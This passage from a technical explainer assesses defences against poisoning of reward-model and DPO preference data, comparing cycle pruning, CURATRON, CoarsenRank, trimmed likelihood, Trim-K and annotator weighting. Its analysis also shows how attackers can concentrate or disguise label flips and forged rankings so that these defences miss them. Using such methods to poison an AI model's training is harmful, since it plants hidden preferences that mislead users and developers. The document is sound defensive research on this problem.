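A roughly constant number of poisoned examples is more likely to be enough when the attacker can inject a trigger or a subject that honest annotators never see. The model also needs enough capacity to learn the exception without changing its other predictions. Preferences about rare topics fall between these cases. If a developer adds a million comparisons about cooking, an attack on medical answers may need no more poisoned examples than before, unless the features that matter for medicine also vary in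 the cooking data. Adding a thousand honest comparisons about medicine could do far more to prevent the attack.

### What a threshold for reward models would have to state

A useful threshold would have to account for the amount of corruption in each feature direction, the attacker's goal and the developer's estimator. Suppose that in each of 1,000 comparisons, the two answers differ only in that one is more concise by one unit, and 700 of the honest labels favour the concise answer. The next table shows how much corruption the fitted preference can withstand.

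| Estimator and data | What must remain true | Corruption it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic fit to single labels | Concise answers score higher | 199 flips |
| Logistic fit to single labels | Odds for concise answers stay at 2 to 1 or better | 33 flips |
| Least absolute deviations, with exact log-odds for each pair | The weight on conciseness is exactly right | 499 corrupted pairs |

In a dataset of 30,000 comparisons, 199 flips are only 0.7% of the labels but 19.9% of those that measure conciseness. A developer therefore can't judge from the dataset-wide rate alone whether the preference for conciseness is safe.

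For injection, the threshold would also need to limit the number of new comparisons, because no share of poisoned data is safe in a direction with no honest evidence. For a neural network, it would need to specify which features define the directions and how far those features can move during training. A count based on the features at the start of training could miss a direction that the network learns from the poisoned data.

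## Which robust methods still protect a reward model?

No robust method is yet guaranteed to protect a neural reward model from targeted attacks. Methods for fixed items need many comparisons of the same pairs, which ordinary reward-model data doesn't contain. Methods for models with shared parameters have proofs only for fixed features, and some did worse in tests than no defence. Changing how developers collect labels looks more promising, particularly asking several people to rank some of the same lists, but nobody has tested this against forged rankings.

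### Cycle pruning has nothing to find

The pruning method from Agarwal and colleagues needs cycles of contradictory comparisons, and the pairs from a single ranking never form such a cycle. No comparisons link the ranked responses to those for other prompts either, so if nobody else ranked the same responses, pruning cannot detect a forged ranking.

Collecting several rankings of each list would expose some contradictions, but the guarantee still wouldn't apply, because it allows no false edges at an item with fewer than 125 edges. A response in a nine-way list has only eight.

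Shared features can partly replace cycles as a source of consistency checks. If the reward is linear and one comparison's feature difference is the sum of two others', its log-odds must be the sum of theirs. A dataset of 30,000 comparisons and 1,000 features has at least 29,000 independent checks of this kind. But these checks need accurate log-odds, and a single label only records which response won. If honest annotators choose the better response 75% of the time, two honest labels on pairs with the same feature difference contradict each other 37.5% of the time, so a contradiction is weak evidence of an attack.

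### Comparing annotators through shared parameters

Byzantine Spectral Ranking asks many voters about the same pairs and flags those far from the median. With one label per pair, there is no useful median. However, a developer could compare annotators who judged different pairs by how their labels push the shared parameters. For annotator *a*, with $n_a$ comparisons, the average push is

$$g_a=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i\in a}(1-p_i)\,v_i$$

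where $p_i$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to label *i*. If annotators have similar preferences and receive comparisons at random, the pushes from honest annotators should cluster near zero.

Comparing annotators' choices works well against an annotator with a broad aim, such as favoring longer responses. Suppose 40 people each label 750 pairs of responses that differ in length, and honest annotators pick the longer one half the time. The share of longer picks then varies between honest annotators with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. Someone who always picks the longer response is 27 standard deviations from the average. A dishonest annotator who stays within three standard deviations can pick the longer response at most about 55.5% of the time, which raises the share for the whole dataset by only 0.14 percentage points.

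The check is much weaker when the attacker has a narrow aim. In the earlier example where only 100 of the 30,000 comparisons matter to the attacker, each annotator sees two or three of them. An honest annotator with no preference would choose the same side in all three about a quarter of the time, so even the 20 dishonest annotators needed to falsify half of those labels wouldn't stand out.

Checking more directions also raises more false alarms. With 4,096 features and 40 annotators, a limit of three standard deviations would produce about 440 by chance. The proof from Datar and colleagues doesn't cover this version of their idea, because it relies on voters answering the same questions.

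### How dense a matrix CURATRON needs

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies fixed-item theory directly to language-model responses. For *n* responses to one prompt, it puts the probability that each response beats each other one into an *n* × *n* matrix. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds in row *i* and column *j* are $u_i-u_j$, so the log-odds matrix has rank two, meaning that every column is a combination of the same two columns. False entries usually raise the rank. Robust principal component analysis splits the matrix into a rank-two part and a small number of errors.

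The guarantee for complete data requires many comparisons of every pair of responses. With $n$ responses to a prompt, it allows at most $n/(1024\mu^2)$ false entries per response, where μ is at least 1 and depends on how the scores are spread. To tolerate even one false entry per response, a developer would need at least 1,024 responses to the same prompt, which form 523,776 pairs.

CURATRON handles missing pairs. For *n* responses, it needs on the order of *n* log *n* randomly chosen pairs, but its proof requires on the order of $n^4$ comparisons of each pair, and more if scores are close. With nine responses, $n^4$ is 6,561. The proof also assumes that each error is no larger than roughly the smallest score gap divided by *n*, so it doesn't cover an ordinary reversal of a clear preference.

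A single nine-way ranking covers all 36 pairs, but only once each, so every win share is 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite. Even with enough votes, an attacker who controlled all of them could reverse the scores without being detected this way, because all the log-odds would change sign and the matrix would still have rank two.

The method outperformed its guarantee in small tests. With 15 responses to one prompt, Nguyen and colleagues recovered the exact matrix from about 60% of the 105 pairs when none were false. With no pairs missing, they could recover it when 10% were false, or 40% after they added 15 artificial responses that were clearly worse than the real ones. But the original entries were exact probabilities calculated from an AI judge's scores, so the tests had no sampling noise.

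They also tested whether the repair could protect a model trained with DPO. They took up to 34 responses to each of 80 prompts, added five dismissive replies per prompt, such as "I don't have the time to deal with that", and falsified the comparisons to rank these near the top. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares two models' answers, the model trained on the corrupted data never beat GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 8.2% with the original data and 10.8% with the repaired data. This is encouraging for developers with dense comparisons, but Nguyen and colleagues built the matrices from AI ratings because they found no suitable public dataset of pairwise comparisons.

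### CoarsenRank weakens every ranking equally

CoarsenRank, from Pan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification*, needs no repeated comparisons. It addresses rankings that don't quite fit a single Plackett–Luce model, for example because people have different tastes. It raises the likelihood of each of the *N* rankings to the same power:

$$\tau_N=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+N}$$

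A smaller α allows a larger mismatch between the data and the model. With *N* = 9,000 and α = 1,000, each ranking has one-tenth of its usual weight relative to the prior, which describes the scores the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data.

Developers could apply the same formula to a reward model, but it would mostly act as stronger regularization. It reduces the weight of false and honest rankings equally, so the attacker's share of the evidence doesn't change. Stronger regularization still helps where there is no honest evidence. In the earlier injection example, where no clean pairs differ in the target feature, giving each comparison one-tenth of its weight raises the number of injections needed from 64 to 633. However, this reduction in weight would also suppress an honest preference supported by few comparisons.

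CoarsenRank improved on an ordinary Plackett–Luce fit on four real datasets, but none of those tests included a targeted attacker. Pan and colleagues chose how to measure the mismatch partly because rank aggregation doesn't need to be tested on new items, but a reward model's main purpose is to score new responses.

### Discarding the least likely comparisons

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, start from a linear reward with shared parameters. Their attacker can change both the labels and the features of up to a share ε of the comparisons. To estimate the reward, they use *trimmed maximum likelihood*, which fits the parameters to whichever $(1-\varepsilon)N$ comparisons make the likelihood highest:

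$$\max_\theta\ \max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\ \sum_{i\in S}\log\sigma(\theta^\top v_i)$$

The algorithm first rescales the features and filters out suspicious ones. Finding the best subset of comparisons is hard, so it then alternates between keeping the comparisons that the current parameters make most likely and refitting the parameters to them. Finally, it uses a robust reinforcement learning method to choose the policy.

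The guarantees bound how much reward the policy loses compared with a target policy. The loss depends on the coverage of the data and on ε. With the other quantities fixed and enough data, the three main results are:

| What the comparisons must cover | Growth of the bound with ε | Improvement when ε falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | Almost proportional to ε | Nearly 50 times |
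| Directions that matter for comparing the target policy with another policy | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for small ε | About 3 times |
| The same, plus a condition on the target policy's average features | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 10 times |

The strictest condition allows almost no corruption when there are many features. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of the average feature covariance to be at least ξ and the corrupted fraction ε to be at most ξ/5. If responses are single steps and their feature vectors have length at most 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most 4, so with *d* features ξ can't exceed 4/*d*. Ten features could allow up to 8% corruption, but 4,096 features allow at most about 0.02%, or five comparisons in 30,000.

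Coverage matters because trimming can discard the honest labels. Suppose only ten comparisons measure some feature, all ten honest labels agree, and an attacker flips six. If trimming removes the four remaining honest labels, the false preference fits the remaining data perfectly. An ordinary fit would keep those four labels, which would limit the damage.

Trimming also distorts clean data. If 750 of 1,000 honest labels favour the more detailed answer, the odds are three to one. A developer who wrongly assumes that 10% of the labels are false would discard 100 of the other 250 labels, which raises the odds to five to one. The theory allows for this error, but in practice a developer has to guess ε, the fraction of false labels.

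Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations, in a large grid world with linear rewards. They leave non-linear rewards and language-model fine-tuning to future work.

### Trimming the pairs that could do most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) presents a defence that uses the flip identity to limit damage without trying to find false labels. It gives every pair an impact score, $s_i=\beta\|v_i\|$, the length of the vector that a flip would add to the DPO gradient. Swapping the winner and loser doesn't change this length, so a developer can calculate it from poisoned data.

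*Trim-K* deletes the *K* pairs with the highest scores, where *K* is an upper limit on the number of flips. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps them with reduced weight, lowest for the pairs with the highest scores. If δ is the largest score among the pairs that Trim-K keeps and $s_{(j)}$ is the *j*th highest score overall, the difference between the gradient in training and the clean gradient is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{clean bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

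The parameters can move from those of clean DPO by at most the sum of two terms, divided by a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. The terms are the clean bias, which comes from discarding honest information, and the surviving attack, which comes from flips among the pairs that remain. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, parameters that stay within a fixed region, and at most *K* flips.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 2 and the rest have a score of 0.5. Without a defence, 50 flips can change the average gradient by up to 0.1. Trimming 50 pairs limits the surviving attack to 0.026, but the bound on the clean bias is 0.125, so the total bound rises to 0.151. The formula above always gives a worse bound than having no defence, because it adds two terms to the bound for ordinary DPO, $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$. Trimming improves the worst case only if the actual clean bias is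 well below its bound, as when the deleted pairs express much the same preferences as the others.

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and a log-linear policy. Each attack flipped 30% of the labels, far more than most successful attacks flipped in earlier experiments. One attack flipped the pairs with the highest impact scores, while a targeted attack chose flips that pushed the policy towards a specified target. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy that DPO learned from clean labels, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt, where zero means the policies are identical. The penalty regularizes the policy by keeping its parameters close to those of the reference policy.

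| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
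| Noise-robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. Against the targeted attack, it deleted only 42% of the false labels, along with many honest ones, and did worse than ordinary DPO. Most of the improvement in that test came from the penalty. Adding Trim-K to the penalty lowered the divergence by a further 9%. However, WDPO, a method designed for changes in the data distribution, did better than either.

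The zero divergences for Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K without an attack come from setting *K* to zero, as a developer would if they knew there was no attack. With clean data and *K* set to 48,000, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

The researchers then repeated the targeted attack on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs from each. They measured divergence over the two responses in each held-out pair, so these numbers aren't comparable with those above.

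| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

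Under the 5% attack, combining trimming with the penalty at least roughly doubled the divergence. Under the 30% attack, it greatly reduced the divergence, but nearly all the benefit came from the penalty. The 5% attack was too small to get close to its target, so these tests don't show how Trim-K would perform against a narrow attack that needs few flips.

With 20% of labels flipped, the divergence for Trim-K without the penalty generally rose as the assumed *K* increased, so choosing *K* correctly didn't solve the problem. On HH-RLHF, the divergence rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 when the developer assumed a *K* of 32%.

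A small neural test gave a similar result. The researchers trained a network with eight hidden units and 272 adjustable parameters on fixed text features. With 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating the impact scores every 500 training steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. But the proof doesn't extend to this network, because the effect of a flip changes during training. The test also differs from normal reward model training, which would change the text features.

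Impact scores also ignore how well the data covers each direction. In the earlier dataset with 90 comparisons for feature A and ten for feature B, all 100 have the same score, although flipping a comparison for B changes B's weight nine times as much as flipping one for A changes A's weight. A developer could use leverage to identify the ten comparisons for B, but deleting them would also remove all the honest evidence about B.

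### Why corrections for random errors fail

Noise-robust DPO did better than any other method against random flips and worse than any other against targeted ones. It assumes that each label has the same independent chance ε of being flipped, and replaces the loss ℓ(*z*) with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(z)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z$$

where *z* is the score gap in favour of the labelled winner. Random flips shrink score gaps, so the extra term widens them again. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the clean loss. But the term rewards a wider gap for every label, including the false ones.

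For a feature that differs by one unit between the two responses in every relevant comparison, the correction changes an observed win share *q* to $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. Suppose the responses differ in politeness in 250 of 1,000 comparisons and in detail in the other 750, and honest annotators prefer the more polite or more detailed response 70% of the time. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowers both win shares to 66% on average, and the correction restores them to 70%.

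An attacker with the same budget flips 100 politeness labels, which lowers the politeness share to 30%. The correction lowers it further, to 25%, and raises the share for detail, whose labels the attacker left alone, from 70% to 75%. It therefore strengthens the false preference and overstates the honest one. This happens even though the developer knew the correct overall rate of false labels, because the correction assumes they are spread evenly and the attacker concentrated them on politeness.

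DR-DPO fails for a different reason. It reduces the weight of labels to which the model assigns low probability, which helps if those labels are false. But once an attack has changed the model's preferences, honest labels can be the ones with low probability. The robust listwise loss described earlier wasn't designed to handle a few forged rankings either.

More general poisoning defences haven't reliably protected reward models either. In their 2024 study of attacks on these models, Wu and colleagues tested several leading defences designed for other kinds of poisoning. None worked consistently, and in the LLaMA-7B safety test the attack remained nearly 100% effective. They point out that defences against false labels mostly come from classification, where the learning problem has a different structure. Preferences also have no objectively correct answer, so even a human reviewer can't be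 sure whether an odd choice is false or just unusual.

The influence functions described earlier can find some false labels, but only with trusted comparisons that show the preference under attack.

### What whole rankings and known annotators add

A forged ranking can be easier to recognize than a forged pair if the model has learned roughly the right order from honest data on other prompts. Suppose three responses have score gaps of 2 between neighbours. An honest annotator would misorder any given neighbouring pair about 12% of the time, but would reverse the whole ranking only about once in 530 lists. Trimming the least likely rankings would therefore catch a full reversal more reliably than trimming single pairs would. An attacker could avoid this by swapping only the top two responses and leaving the third last, which honest annotators also do about 12% of the time.

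Developers could also apply Trim-K to whole rankings. With rank breaking, the length of each pair's feature difference doesn't depend on the label, so the sum of these lengths over a list limits how far any false order could move the gradient. If this sum, multiplied by β, replaces the impact score, the same proof gives a bound for up to *K* forged rankings. Averaging the loss over each list's pairs divides the sum by the number of pairs. The bound has the same weakness as before, because it also includes the effect of discarding honest lists.

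Having several people rank the same list provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model. To limit the extra work, a developer could have three people rank a random tenth of the lists, without telling annotators which ones. For 33,000 lists and 40 contractors, this adds 20% to the number of rankings and puts a quarter of each contractor's rankings on shared lists. If one contractor forged ten rankings, the chance that none would be on a shared list is about 6%. If four of the 40 contractors were dishonest, only about 2% of the shared lists would have at least two of them, enough to outvote an honest annotator.

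A single forged ranking would still fall outside the shared lists 75% of the time. Shared lists are therefore better for finding dishonest annotators than for correcting every label. They don't help if someone tampers with the finished dataset, unless the developer keeps a secure copy of the original labels.

A developer who finds an unreliable annotator could reduce the weight of all that person's rankings. Pan and colleagues tested two existing models that do this, CrowdBT and PeerGrader, on fixed items with ordinary human errors. Both worked well on a dataset in which 41 people each gave at least 60 labels, but added little on three others, where people gave between one and 42 labels. Hired contractors would usually give enough labels for these models to work well, but many users of a public chatbot wouldn't.

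Weighting annotators also has risks. A patient attacker can answer honestly on most lists to earn a high weight, then lie only on the lists that matter to the attack. Honest people with unusual views may also lose influence. Nguyen and colleagues raise this second concern about their own filter and suggest checking whether what it removes came from a minority group rather than attackers.

Researchers have tested trimming on pairwise DPO data and annotator weighting on fixed items. None of the experiments described here tests whole-ranking trimming, annotator weighting or shared lists against a coordinated attack on a neural reward model trained on k-way labels.

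| Method | What it requires | Does reward-model data meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle pruning | Contradictory cycles, many edges per item and many comparisons per edge | No |
| Byzantine Spectral Ranking | Many randomly assigned voters on the same pairs | No, unless developers collect many repeated labels |
| CURATRON | Many responses per prompt, thousands of comparisons per pair and limited errors | No |
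| CoarsenRank | Rankings that roughly fit one model, with no targeted attacker | Not when someone poisons the data |
| Trimmed maximum likelihood | Linear reward, known corruption share and good coverage | Only with few features and even coverage |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Fixed features and a correct upper limit on flips | Only if the features stay fixed; developers rarely know the limit |
| Noise-robust DPO | Independent flips at a known rate | Roughly for ordinary errors; not for chosen flips |
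| Influence-function detection | Trusted comparisons that show the preference under attack | Only if the developer anticipates the attack |
| Trimming whole rankings | Honest data that predicts the order, or fixed features for impact scores | Sometimes |
| Weighting by annotator | Known identities and dozens of labels per person | Usually for hired teams; often not for chatbot users |
| Repeated rankings of shared lists | Several independent people on randomly chosen lists | Rarely, but developers could collect them |
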